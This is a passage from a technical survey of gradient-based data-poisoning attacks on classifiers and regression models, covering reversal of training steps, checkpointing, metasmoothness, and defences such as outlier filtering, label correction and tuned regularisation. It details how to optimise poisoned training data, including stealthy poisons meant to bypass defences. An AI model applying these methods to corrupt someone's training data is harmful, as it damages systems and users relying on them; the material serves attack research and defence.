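The backward recursion evaluates its second derivatives at the weights from before each update, so the perturber needs every intermediate set of weights as well as the final one. Saving them all during training can require a lot of storage. Maclaurin and colleagues considered a network whose weights fill about one gigabyte. If training updates those weights tens of thousands of times, the saved copies take up tens of terabytes.

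Running standard automatic differentiation software on the whole training run would take even more memory, because it stores the intermediate result of every operation. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this would take terabytes even for a toy network that reads handwritten digits. The recursion needs only the weights, because it can redo the operations inside each step when it reaches that step.

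Storing the full training history is easy for small models. The 60-step logistic regression on handwritten digits has 7,850 weights, so its history is 471,000 numbers, or under two megabytes at four bytes each. But Muñoz-González and colleagues wanted a method that also works for large networks, so they undo the updates instead of storing them.

### Undoing a step of momentum

Maclaurin and colleagues introduced the reversal of training updates because storing every state was impractical for large models. Muñoz-González and colleagues also credit Domke with the idea, but he did not reverse any updates. His algorithms take the earlier states as given, and he notes that one of them stores every state. He considered the storage a minor issue because he meant the methods for short runs, and his own had at most 15 steps.

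Their method depends on momentum, which gives the weights a velocity $v$, a running average of recent downhill directions. Each step updates the velocity and then moves the weights along it:

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha v_{t+1}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old velocity survives, and $\alpha$ is the step size. To undo the step, the perturber subtracts the velocity's contribution to get the old weights, computes the gradient there, and uses it to get the old velocity:

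$$w_t = w_{t+1} - \alpha v_{t+1}, \qquad v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_t)}{\gamma}$$

Each line uses only quantities the perturber already has. (The forward algorithm that Maclaurin and colleagues print moves the weights along the old velocity $v_t$, but their backward algorithm assumes the new one.)

The one-weight model from the worked example illustrates this. Its slope at $x=1$ is $2w-1$. With $\gamma = \alpha = 0.5$ and weight and velocity both starting at zero, the first step gives velocity 0.5 and weight 0.25, and the second gives velocity 0.5 and weight 0.5. Reversing the second step gives an earlier weight of $0.5 - 0.5\times0.5 = 0.25$. The slope there is $-0.5$, so the earlier velocity is $(0.5 - 0.25)/0.5 = 0.5$. Both match the forward values exactly, and another backward step returns both to zero.

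### Keeping the bits that rounding destroys

On a real computer this fails over a long run. Multiplying the velocity by $\gamma$ pushes its last digits beyond the precision of the number format, so the computer drops them. The backward pass divides by $\gamma$, which magnifies the error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, each division enlarges it by 11%, and a hundred divisions enlarge it by a factor of nearly 38,000. Maclaurin and colleagues found that the reversed run ends far from its true starting point and usually overflows.

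More precise arithmetic only postpones the failure, because training is supposed to lose information. Ideally, every set of starting weights would lead to the same minimum, so the starting weights could not be recovered from the final ones. Setting $\gamma = 1$ prevents this loss of information, but then training never converges.

Maclaurin and colleagues therefore save what rounding would discard. They hold the weights and velocities as 64-bit integers and write $\gamma$ as a ratio such as 9/10. To multiply a velocity by 9/10, they divide it by 10, put the remainder in a separate integer called the buffer, and multiply the quotient by 9. A remainder from 0 to 9 takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to store. The new velocity is a multiple of 9, so they can add a number from 0 to 8 to it and recover that number later. Taking this number from the buffer frees $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits, so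 the buffer grows by only about 0.15 bits per velocity per step.

Suppose the velocity is 86 and the buffer holds 5. Dividing 86 by 10 gives 8 with remainder 6, so the buffer becomes $5 \times 10 + 6 = 56$ and the velocity becomes $8 \times 9 = 72$. Dividing the buffer by 9 gives 6 with remainder 2. The 6 stays in the buffer, and the 2 is added to the velocity, which becomes 74. Reversing this starts by dividing 74 by 9, which gives 8 with remainder 2, so the buffer was $6 \times 9 + 2 = 56$. Dividing 56 by 10 gives the old buffer, 5, with remainder 6, so the old velocity was $8 \times 10 + 6 = 86$. The exact product, $86 \times 0.9$, is 77.4 rather than 74, but with 64-bit integers such discrepancies affect only the last few digits.

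Storing a new 32-bit number at every step would take about 200 times as much memory. For the one-gigabyte network, 10,000 steps would need roughly 48 gigabytes instead of ten terabytes. At $\gamma = 0.98$, the saving is about a thousandfold. The memory needed still grows with every step, and the trainer has to use integer arithmetic, which Engstrom and colleagues say current large-scale training does not support.

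Maclaurin and colleagues demonstrated this method by learning the ten digit images described earlier, pixel by pixel. Some of the best pixel values they found were negative. No real image could contain such values, and a perturber's projection step would rule them out.

Other optimisers with a memory of past gradients can be reversed in a similar way. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), a paper on transferring model weights during reinforcement learning, gives a formula for undoing one step of AdamW, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The formula uses the current weights and AdamW's stored averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It too is exact only without rounding error.

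### Retracing plain gradient descent

The 2017 attack used gradient descent without momentum. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that this procedure can also be traced backwards exactly if the step size is fixed. Undoing an update exactly would mean adding back the gradient at the earlier weights:

$$w_{t-1} = w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_{t-1})$$

But those are the weights the perturber is trying to find. The published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead:

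$$w_{t-1} \approx w_t + \eta\,\nabla_w\mathcal{L}(w_t)$$

In the two-step example, training moved the weight from 0 to 0.25 to 0.375, with $\eta = 0.25$. The slope at 0.375 is $-0.25$, so the approximate reversal gives $0.375 - 0.0625 = 0.3125$, while the true earlier weight is 0.25. A second reversed step gives 0.219, while the true starting weight is 0.

These errors carry over to the poison gradient, which comes to 0.132 with the reversed weights instead of the correct 0.078. The published algorithm also evaluates the second derivatives one step late, and with both problems the result is 0.166, more than twice the correct value. The sign is still correct, so the perturber would move the point in the right direction.

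Smaller learning rates make the approximate reversal more accurate. On a quadratic loss, in a direction with curvature $h$, each training step multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1-\eta h$, and each reversed step multiplies it by $1+\eta h$. A step and its reversal therefore multiply the distance by $1-\eta^2h^2$. After 200 steps forwards and 200 back, the parameters are 98% as far from the minimum as they started if $\eta h = 0.01$, but only 13% as far if $\eta h = 0.1$. The damage that Muñoz-González and colleagues report is still valid, because they measured it by training classifiers on the poisoned data, but a more accurate gradient might have found more damaging poisons.

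*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that an update has an exact inverse when the learning rate $\eta$ is below $1/M$, where $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. If two different sets of weights arrived at the same place after one update, the distance between them would equal $\eta$ times the difference between their gradients. But that is at most $\eta M$ times the distance itself, which is impossible because $\eta M$ is less than one. In the example $M = 2$, so the guarantee covers learning rates below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every starting weight lands on the minimum in a single step, so the starting weight can't be recovered.

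Knowing that an inverse exists does not give a formula for it. The earlier weights are the solution of another optimisation problem:

$$w_{t-1} = \arg\min_{w}\; \tfrac12\|w - w_t\|^2 - \eta\,\mathcal{L}(w)$$

One way to solve it is to guess the earlier weights, compute the gradient at the guess, add $\eta$ times that gradient to $w_t$, and use the result as the next guess. Starting from 0.375, this gives 0.3125, then 0.28125, then 0.265625, halving the error each time. The 2017 formula is the first round of this procedure. Ten rounds would cut the error about a thousandfold but require ten gradient evaluations per training step.

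Even then, rounding sets a limit. In the example, each forward step halves the weight's distance to 0.5. After a little over 50 steps in 64-bit arithmetic, the weight rounds to exactly 0.5, and no backward method can recover its earlier values.

Engstrom and colleagues say that stochastic gradient descent, the usual version with random batches, is not reversible without momentum. Given the 2016 proof, this is too strong if taken literally, but it is right for practical purposes. The proof also requires a loss that is twice continuously differentiable, so it does not cover the many networks that use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink at zero.

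### Saving a few states and rerunning the rest

A perturber can save occasional training states, called checkpoints, and regenerate the others during the backward pass by running training forwards again from a checkpoint. This avoids having to reverse any training steps. If the batches and all random choices are the same, the rerun passes through the same weights as before, including their rounding errors.

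Domke had already pointed to a 1992 version of checkpointing that needs only logarithmic storage. Maclaurin and colleagues also considered checkpointing, but thought it would take too much memory for large networks trained on thousands of batches. It has since proved more practical than they expected. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (2025) describes checkpointing as common practice, and Engstrom and colleagues used it to differentiate through the training of models with up to two billion parameters.

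The REPLAY algorithm divides the training run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment and divides it into $k$ smaller segments in the same way. It keeps subdividing the last segment until $k$ consecutive states are in memory. The backward pass differentiates through those steps, then REPLAY deletes the states and moves on to the preceding segment.

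With eight states, numbered 0 to 7, and $k=2$, the first run saves states 0 and 4. The algorithm then reruns training from state 4, saves state 6, and takes one more step to reach state 7. The backward pass uses states 7 and 6 and discards them. One step from state 4 then gives state 5. The algorithm does the same for states 0 to 3.

For $n = T + 1$ states, REPLAY stores at most $k\log_k n$ of them at a time and takes about $1 + \log_k T$ times the computation of the original training run, before counting the backward steps. For a run with 4,096 states, the choice of $k$ has these effects:

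| Segments per level ($k$) | Most states in storage | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 13 |
| 8 | 32 | 5 |
| 16 | 48 | 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 3 |

Going from 2 to 8 segments is worthwhile because it adds only eight stored states and avoids eight training runs. If each state takes up one gigabyte, $k=8$ needs 32 gigabytes, whereas storing every state needs about four terabytes. With momentum or AdamW, each state is larger because it also includes the optimiser's running averages.

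The backward steps add to this. According to Engstrom and colleagues, differentiating through a gradient calculation takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic and can't use some of the specialised software that speeds up normal training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the total as comparable to training itself, which is fair if "comparable" can mean several times as much.

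One backward pass gives the gradient for every poisoned example at once if the perturber's goal is a single number, such as the average validation loss. Separate gradients for a hundred test images would take a hundred passes. Other fields use the method to trace the influence of training data. *GUILD* (2026), for instance, applies REPLAY to find how individual demonstrations affect a policy that learns by imitation.

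### When an exact gradient is useless

REPLAY removes the memory problem and the reversal error, but when Engstrom and colleagues applied it to standard training routines, they found that its gradients were often infinite and generally no help for optimisation. This happened even though the calculation was exact, because the outcome of training did not change smoothly with the data.

Suppose, for instance, that changing a pixel by $x$ gave a final loss of

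$$f(x) = x + 0.001\,\sin(10{,}000\,x)$$

On a graph this looks like a straight line with slope 1, because the ripple is tiny. But its derivative is $1 + 10\cos(10{,}000\,x)$, which oscillates between $-9$ and $11$. A perturber who followed the exact derivative would often move the pixel the wrong way.

Maclaurin and colleagues saw this when they trained a network with two hidden layers for only 50 steps and plotted the final loss and its gradient against the learning rate. At high learning rates, the gradient no longer indicated how the loss behaved over any useful distance. To avoid this, they started with small learning rates and stopped when the gradient began to grow.

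Such growth comes from the factor $I - \eta\nabla_w^2\mathcal{L}$ in the recursion. Near a well-behaved minimum, the factor shrinks the influence of early steps. But where the curvature is negative or larger than $2/\eta$, it makes part of the gradient grow, and even slight growth is a problem over thousands of steps.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) scored blocks of training text by predicting how removing them would change a language model's loss on test problems. The model had 86 million parameters and was learning arithmetic. They measured the gradient growing by 0.4–0.5% per step going backwards through the run. At 0.45% per step, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic after about 20,000 steps, and their run had 30,518. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers.

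Limiting the gradient's size while running training backwards made every score finite but not useful. When data was removed and the model retrained, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Differentiating through short stretches of training worked much better. On a model with 152 million parameters, four windows of 100 steps gave correlations from 0.86 to 0.99. A 400-step window on the smaller model gave $-0.08$. Batch size changed along with window length in those tests, so length may not fully explain the difference.

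These scores also depended heavily on the run. With a different seed, batch size or optimiser, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at 0.09 at most. This should worry a perturber who doesn't know the trainer's seed, though removing text differs from altering pixels. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, report that gradients through training predict the effect of removing data almost perfectly. But they assume a smooth training procedure with all its randomness fixed, conditions that are hard to meet over long runs.

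### Measuring and improving metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues define *metasmoothness* as how steadily the outcome of training responds to changes in its inputs, such as the pixels of the training images. To estimate it, they train the same model three times. The first run uses the original data, the second adds a small random change $h\mathbf{v}$ to the pixels of 1,000 training images, and the third adds twice as much. Everything else stays fixed, including the order of the batches.

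If training responds smoothly, a weight that rose between the first run and the second should keep rising between the second and the third. Writing $\theta_0$, $\theta_h$ and $\theta_{2h}$ for the three sets of final weights, the score is

$$\hat S = \frac{\sum_j d_j\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta_{h,j} - \theta_{0,j})\,\mathrm{sgn}(\theta_{2h,j} - \theta_{h,j})}{\sum_j d_j}, \qquad d_j = |\theta_{2h,j} - \theta_{0,j}|$$

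Each weight counts as $+1$ if it kept its direction and $-1$ if it reversed, and weights that ended further from where they started count for more. Suppose that across the three runs one weight goes from 1.00 to 1.02 to 1.05, and another from 0.50 to 0.53 to 0.52. The first keeps its direction and ends 0.05 from its start, while the second reverses and ends 0.02 from its start, so the score is $(0.05 - 0.02)/0.07 \approx 0.43$. If every weight kept its direction, the score would be 1. If the three runs ended at unrelated weights, agreements and reversals would cancel on average, and the score would be near zero.

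Because the test never computes a gradient through training, a low score points to the training procedure rather than to numerical faults in REPLAY. The test samples only one random direction around one dataset, a small fraction of the changes a perturber might make. Still, Engstrom and colleagues found that it strongly predicted how far they could raise a classifier's validation loss by following the gradient.

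They used the score to compare ways of training ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Wider networks and a suitable batch size helped. So did placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using statistics from the whole batch, before the activation functions instead of after. Shrinking the network's final outputs was also important, and in their poisoning experiments they divided these outputs by ten.

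For those experiments they also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each small patch of the image, so a tiny change in a pixel can switch which value gets through, which doesn't happen with averaging. When they used Adam, which divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average, they added a small positive constant under the root. Without it, the gradient can become extremely large, because the slope of a square root is infinite at zero.

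The smoothest routines were not always the most accurate, but they came close, so a perturber loses little by using one for the surrogate model. The perturber cannot control which routine the trainer uses, so Engstrom and colleagues computed poisons using a smooth routine and then trained a model on them with a standard one. The poisons still did substantial damage, though less than with the smooth routine.

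## Attacks on small classifiers, and defences against them

### Spam and ransomware

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tried back-gradient poisoning on two security datasets. Spambase contains 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with 54 features that record whether particular words are present. The Ransomware dataset contains 549 harmless programs and 530 samples of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. The Ransomware dataset's 400 yes-or-no features describe what each program did when it ran, such as which system functions it called.

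They attacked three models on each dataset: logistic regression, Adaline and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units. The network is shallow, and on Spambase it has fewer than 600 weights. They trained each model on 100 examples, gave the attacker another 400 for validation, and measured the damage on the rest. They added up to 20 poisoned points, unrolling between 80 and 200 training steps depending on the model. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

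An attacker who knew the model fully and controlled 15% of the training data raised the error on Spambase to about 30% for the two linear classifiers and 25% for the neural network. By comparison, a filter that let every email through would be wrong 39% of the time. On the Ransomware dataset, the neural network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

These are large effects, but the training sets were tiny. An attacker would have to add about 17,600 poisoned emails to 100,000 clean ones to reach the same 15% share. Optimising that many points one at a time would take an enormous amount of computation.

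### Transfer between models

Muñoz-González and colleagues also computed poisons on one type of model and trained another type on them. Poisons made for logistic regression worked about as well on Adaline, and vice versa. This is plausible because both models separate the classes with a flat boundary, so a point that tilts one boundary should tilt the other similarly. Poisons from either linear model did less, but still noticeable, damage to the neural network. Poisons made for the network did much less damage to the linear models.

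They concluded that poisons can transfer between learning algorithms, which earlier work had shown only for adversarial examples, and that transfer from nonlinear to linear models seems weaker. On this evidence, a linear surrogate looks like the better choice for a perturber who doesn't know the trainer's model. But the perturber in these tests had the trainer's exact 100 training examples and didn't know only the learning algorithm, so the results are weak evidence about a perturber who has to guess the data as well.

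### Handwritten digits

The next experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a logistic regression classifier that distinguished all ten. Muñoz-González and colleagues trained it on 1,000 images, with 1,000 more for validation and 8,000 for testing. Adding sixty poisoned images, just under 6% of the enlarged training set, almost doubled the error rate. Adding ordinary images with random wrong labels did much less harm, so the damage came mainly from the optimised pixels. The damage was spread fairly evenly over the digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to poison.

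The targeted attack was meant to make the classifier label 8s as 3s. Its poisoning points started as 3s labelled "8" and 8s labelled "3". Forty of these points, less than 4% of the training set, raised the error rate on 8s from about 20% to 50%, and most of the misclassified 8s were labelled as 3s. The outer goal included nothing to protect the other digits, but the only reported side effect was a slight rise in errors on 3s.

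### The convolutional network

The last test was the only one on a deep network, a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image. Earlier work had frozen a deep network's features and poisoned a logistic regression trained on them. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead computed the gradient through every layer.

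To keep the problem small, the experiment used three digits (1, 5 and 6), 1,000 training images, 10 poisoned images and five random splits. The attack made two passes over the poisoned images, using a line search to reduce the number of training runs. The network's error rose slightly but not significantly, and random label flips had no substantial effect either. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random flips raised it only to 2.1%.

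The poisons did not transfer between models here either. Those made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and those made for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did.

The poisons barely affected the deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues suggested that such networks may be more resilient to a very small share of poison, but said the main limitation of their work was that they had not tested them thoroughly. A weak attack would also explain the result. The optimisation may have hardly changed the poisons, which looked identical to the original images, whereas those optimised against logistic regression had visibly changed. Muñoz-González and colleagues likened the invisible changes to adversarial examples, but adversarial examples do fool the network. The attack also computed its gradient from a shortened training run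 that it retraced only approximately, and later attacks did much more damage to deep networks.

### Filtering out unusual examples

A poisoned point in these attacks needs valid feature values, such as pixels between black and white, but it doesn't have to resemble other examples with the same label. With a linear classifier, the point's loss can grow without limit as the point moves away from the decision boundary, so the gradient tends to push it far from the clean data. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-feature problem in which every point had to stay inside a square. The gradient moved the poisoned point to the edge of the square, well away from the examples that shared its label.

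Their defence is to look for such points. The trainer needs some trusted examples, sorted by class. In one version, the trainer scores an example by its distance from the nearest of 20 randomly chosen trusted examples of its class. The threshold for each class is the score that 99% of its trusted examples stay below. The trainer discards any new example that scores above the threshold for its label.

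Paudice and colleagues tested this against the older attack by Xiao and colleagues, which uses the implicit gradient, on linear classifiers. For Spambase they treated the yes-or-no features as continuous while optimising and rounded them at the end, as the 2017 attack had done. On MNIST they used only 1s and 7s. The table gives the percentage of test examples misclassified, with and without the filter:

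| Poison | Spambase, no filter | Spambase, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.2 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 16.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 10% | 17.4 | 11.4 | 21.0 | 7.2 |
| 20% | 19.5 | 11.6 | 39.1 | 7.0 |

The filter removed almost all the harm on Spambase and prevented the worst of it on MNIST, where even 5% poison still left the error well above its clean level. The best way to score examples also depended on the data. A method that estimates how densely packed the examples are did best on Spambase and worst on MNIST, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 features.

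Paudice and colleagues meant the trusted set to be a small, carefully checked fraction of the data, but their tests favoured the trainer by making it as large as the training set, with 200 examples for Spambase and 800 for MNIST. The trainer could have trained on those trusted, labelled examples alone and expected roughly the clean error rate, which on MNIST would have been lower than the error rate with filtering. The filter is more useful when untrusted examples greatly outnumber trusted ones, but the tests did not cover that case.

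They did not run the back-gradient attack either. It has the same outer objective and equally loose limits on the features, so it would probably produce similar outliers on linear models. The nearly unchanged images from the convolutional network would be harder to filter, but they did little harm.

### Flipped labels

An attacker can avoid extreme feature values by changing only the labels. This attack is weaker than an optimised one on an undefended classifier, but harder to filter. On Spambase, Paudice and colleagues found that 20% label-flipped points gave an error of 18.0% without a filter and 14.9% with one. The optimised attack gave a higher error without the filter, 19.5%, but a lower error with it, 11.6%.

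*Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed correcting suspicious labels instead of discarding the examples. For each training example, the trainer finds the $k$ most similar examples and the most common label among them. If the fraction of those $k$ examples with that label is at least a threshold $\eta$, the trainer gives the original example the same label. With $k = 10$ and $\eta = 0.5$, an email labelled legitimate is relabelled as spam if eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled spam.

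Label correction was tested against an attack that chooses which labels to flip greedily. The attack tries flipping each remaining label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that raises the validation loss most. With 100 training examples, choosing 20 flips takes 1,810 training runs. Without a defence, these flips multiplied the error of a linear classifier by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 6.0 on MNIST 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on Spambase. After label correction, the error was close to its level before the attack on the breast cancer data and Spambase, and only slightly higher on MNIST.

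Correction does slight harm when there is no attack, because it also changes some genuine labels where the classes overlap. A higher threshold changes fewer genuine labels but misses more poison. The trainer again needs some trusted data, this time to choose $k$.

The method relies on each false label being outnumbered by true ones nearby. If a perturber places a dozen similar examples close together, all with the same false label, the ten nearest neighbours of each may all share that label. The vote would then leave the false labels unchanged and might even change the labels of genuine examples nearby. Paudice and colleagues left such coordinated points to future work and tested the method only on flipped labels, not on optimised features.

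### Regularisation that adapts to the attack

Another defence, *regularisation*, is already part of ordinary training. It adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, usually to stop the model from fitting noise in its training data. The penalty also limits how far a single example can move the weights.

The earlier example of ten numbers shows the benefit and the cost. There, the trained weight was the mean of nine clean numbers averaging 5 and one number $x_c$ that the perturber chose. Adding a penalty $c\,w^2$ to the training loss changes the weight to

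$$\hat w = \frac{45 + x_c}{10 + c}$$

With $c = 10$, the perturber's number has half as much influence as before. But if all the data are clean, the weight is 2.5 instead of 5. A fixed penalty therefore either leaves the model vulnerable to poisoning or makes it inaccurate when the data are clean.

Xiao and colleagues kept the penalty fixed while adding poison, and found regularised classifiers very vulnerable. In *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters* (2021), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argued that this finding was too pessimistic, because a trainer with a small trusted validation set can retune the penalty when the data change. In the example, if the perturber sets $x_c = 45$, the unpenalised weight is 9. A trainer who knows that trusted data average 5 would choose $c = 8$, which returns the weight to 5.

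A perturber who expects this will choose a different poison. Setting $x_c = -35$ moves the unpenalised weight to 1, the same distance from 5 in the other direction, and a penalty can only shrink it further. A fair test therefore has to let the perturber take the tuning into account. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do this by giving the outer level two opposing aims:

$$\min_{\lambda}\,\max_{D_p \in \Phi}\; L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat w \in \arg\min_w\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\text{tr}} \cup D_p, w) + \tfrac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

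The perturber chooses the poison $D_p$ to raise the validation loss, and the trainer chooses $\lambda$ to lower it. The penalty uses an exponential of $\lambda$, so it stays positive for any value of $\lambda$. One backward pass through training gives the gradients of the validation loss with respect to $D_p$ and $\lambda$. The algorithm then updates $D_p$ by gradient ascent and $\lambda$ by gradient descent.

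The fullest test is in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), by Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues. They used three two-class problems: 0s and 8s from MNIST, trousers and pullovers from a set of clothing pictures, and aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training images, and the trusted set had 500 or 1,000. They replaced up to 35% of the training images with poison, optimising 350 images together, which for CIFAR-10 meant adjusting 1,075,200 values.

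Their algorithm also avoids two problems with the 2017 algorithm. It stores the weights from each training step instead of retracing them approximately, and it evaluates the second derivatives at the weights before each update. Their largest network had 198,785 weights and trained for 800 steps, so the stored weights take up about 640 megabytes at four bytes per number.

For logistic regression, the test error rose significantly as poison was added, both without regularisation and with a penalty tuned on clean data and then left fixed. A very large fixed penalty kept the error much steadier but made the classifier less accurate on clean data, especially for CIFAR-10. With the penalty tuned on the trusted set, the error rose only moderately, and accuracy without an attack was about as good as with no penalty. The tuned penalty grew with the share of poison and then levelled off. The type of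 penalty used in LASSO gave similar protection.

They repeated the attack on networks with two hidden layers, drawing new starting weights for every update of the poison so that the poison would not depend on one set of weights. Without regularisation, these networks were vulnerable too, and the tuned penalty helped them even more than it helped logistic regression. When they gave each layer its own penalty, the penalties on the later layers generally grew faster, which suggests that the attack acted mainly there. These results weaken the case that neural networks naturally resist this kind of poisoning. But the attack poisoned a much larger share of the training data than the 2017 test, which used ten images, and it also used a more accurate gradient, so it is hard to tell which change explains the different result.

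A larger trusted validation set did not always help the trainer, because the perturber in these tests could also see it. With no regularisation, a larger set made the attack stronger on MNIST and CIFAR-10, since the poisons were less closely fitted to a few images. With the tuned penalty, a larger set raised error on MNIST and the clothing pictures but lowered it on CIFAR-10. A perturber who couldn't see the trusted set would presumably do worse, so these tests probably understate the benefit of keeping it secret.

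### Cheaper attacks on linear models

All of these attacks require repeated training, which may be unnecessary for linear models. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Vascon and colleagues (2021) replaced the bilevel problem with a simple heuristic. They build each poisoned point as a weighted mixture of existing training examples, choose the weights to place it where examples of one class are most common, and label it as the other class. This method avoids differentiating through training and searches over a few mixing weights instead of every pixel. On linear classifiers, it did as much damage as the bilevel attacks they compared it with, and sometimes more, in far less time.

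The greedy label flips offer some support for this. With a nominal 20% of poison, they multiplied the Spambase error by 4.5, while the optimised features in the filtering experiment multiplied it by 1.7. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and training set sizes differed, and the greedy search itself needs many training runs. Random flips did much less damage than optimised features on MNIST, so even an attack that uses little compute needs well-chosen points.

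For a linear model, the gradient through training is most useful when the perturber has a goal that a simple rule can't easily achieve, such as balancing an attack's damage against the risk of detection.

### Building stealth into the attack

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, added that balance to the outer goal. They studied regression, where a model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, instead of a category. A number can change by small amounts, so the perturber can optimise the label of each poisoned example along with its features. The new goal is

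$$A = \alpha\,L(D_{\text{val}}, \hat w) - (1-\alpha)\,R(D_p)$$

where $R$ measures the risk of detection. At $\alpha = 1$ the perturber cares only about damage, and lower values give more weight to stealth.

To define $R$, they train a model on clean data and measure $\sigma$, the typical size of its errors. They then shift its predictions up by $\sigma$ and down by $\sigma$, compute the loss of the poisoned points under each shifted model, and multiply the two losses. For a single point whose label differs from the clean model's prediction by $r$, this gives

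$$R = \tfrac14\,(r-\sigma)^2\,(r+\sigma)^2$$

The risk is zero when $r$ is $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$, so the stealth term pulls the point to about the same distance from the prediction as an ordinary noisy example. The risk is $2.25\sigma^4$ at twice that distance and $16\sigma^4$ at three times. A point exactly on the prediction has a small risk of $0.25\sigma^4$, although no filter would flag it. This helps keep the optimiser from placing the point there, where it would do little damage.

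The two parts of the goal can differ greatly in size. In a small artificial example, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.6 made the poison jump straight from obvious outliers to points among the clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore divide the risk by the largest value it reaches when $\alpha = 1$, and the damage by the validation loss from before the current batch of poison was added. With this scaling, lowering $\alpha$ moves the poison gradually towards the clean data.

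They tested the attack on datasets covering loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, each with 253 to 9,868 training examples. Poisoned examples made up as much as 45% of the training set. They argue that this is realistic for sensor networks, where many devices share the same weakness and compromising more of them takes little extra effort. They unrolled 30 to 70 training steps for linear regression and 90 or 100 for neural networks, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the defence.

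Without a defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage, as expected. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared the test error with each defence to the error with none, and found that the defences often increased it. Most did so at $\alpha = 0.1$, the stealthiest setting. Even against the unrestrained attack at $\alpha = 1$, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

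TRIM, one of these defences, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the examples with the smallest errors. This works while clean examples dominate the fit. As the amount of poison increases, the model shifts towards it, until clean examples have the larger errors and TRIM discards them instead. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison when about 24% of the points were poisoned, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

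Two choices in the experiments may make the defences look worse than they are. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set every defence that needs a rejection rate to discard 40% of the examples, however many were poisoned. If only 10% of the data are poisoned, this discards at least a third of the clean examples. They also switched regularisation off, because tuning it on clean data had given a penalty close to zero. But their earlier work had shown that a penalty tuned on clean data is wrong for data under attack. Retuning the penalty on trusted data might have reduced the damage, but they did not test this.

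They also proposed a defence, *BayesClean*, which needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of how much poison there is. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a range of uncertainty around each prediction, and discards examples whose labels fall too far outside that range. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens the range, so the defence is less likely to discard clean examples just because the fit has shifted. In the experiments, it kept only examples whose labels were within half a standard deviation of the prediction. With normally distributed errors and no poison, that range would contain only 38% of the clean examples.

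(The rule as printed compares the size of the label with the size of the upper limit, $|y| \le |\mu + c\,\sigma_*|$, where $\mu$ is the prediction and $\sigma_*$ its standard deviation. Taken literally, with $c = 0.5$, this would accept a label of 0 for a prediction of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The description in the text implies a range on both sides of the prediction.)

BayesClean did better than most other defences once poison exceeded about 20% to 30% of the data, including against stealthy attacks, and was competitive at lower shares. Another defence, DUTI, also did well except on house prices, but it relies on a trusted set of data. Neural networks were harder to protect, and several defences left them with higher errors than no defence. Without a defence, poisoning also produced larger errors in the networks than in linear regression, the opposite of what the 2017 test on digits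 had suggested.

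## Attacks on deep classifiers

Training a linear classifier with a convex loss leads to nearly the same weights from any starting point, so a perturber who has the data can simulate the trainer's run fairly accurately. Training a deep network leads to different weights each time because of the trainer's random choices. Even if a perturber unrolls one long run precisely, the gradient is exact only for that run, which the trainer will almost certainly never repeat.

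For an attack on a single test image, the perturber really wants to lower an average over possible runs:

$$\min_{D_p \in \Phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{w_0,\,\pi}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(w_T)\big]$$

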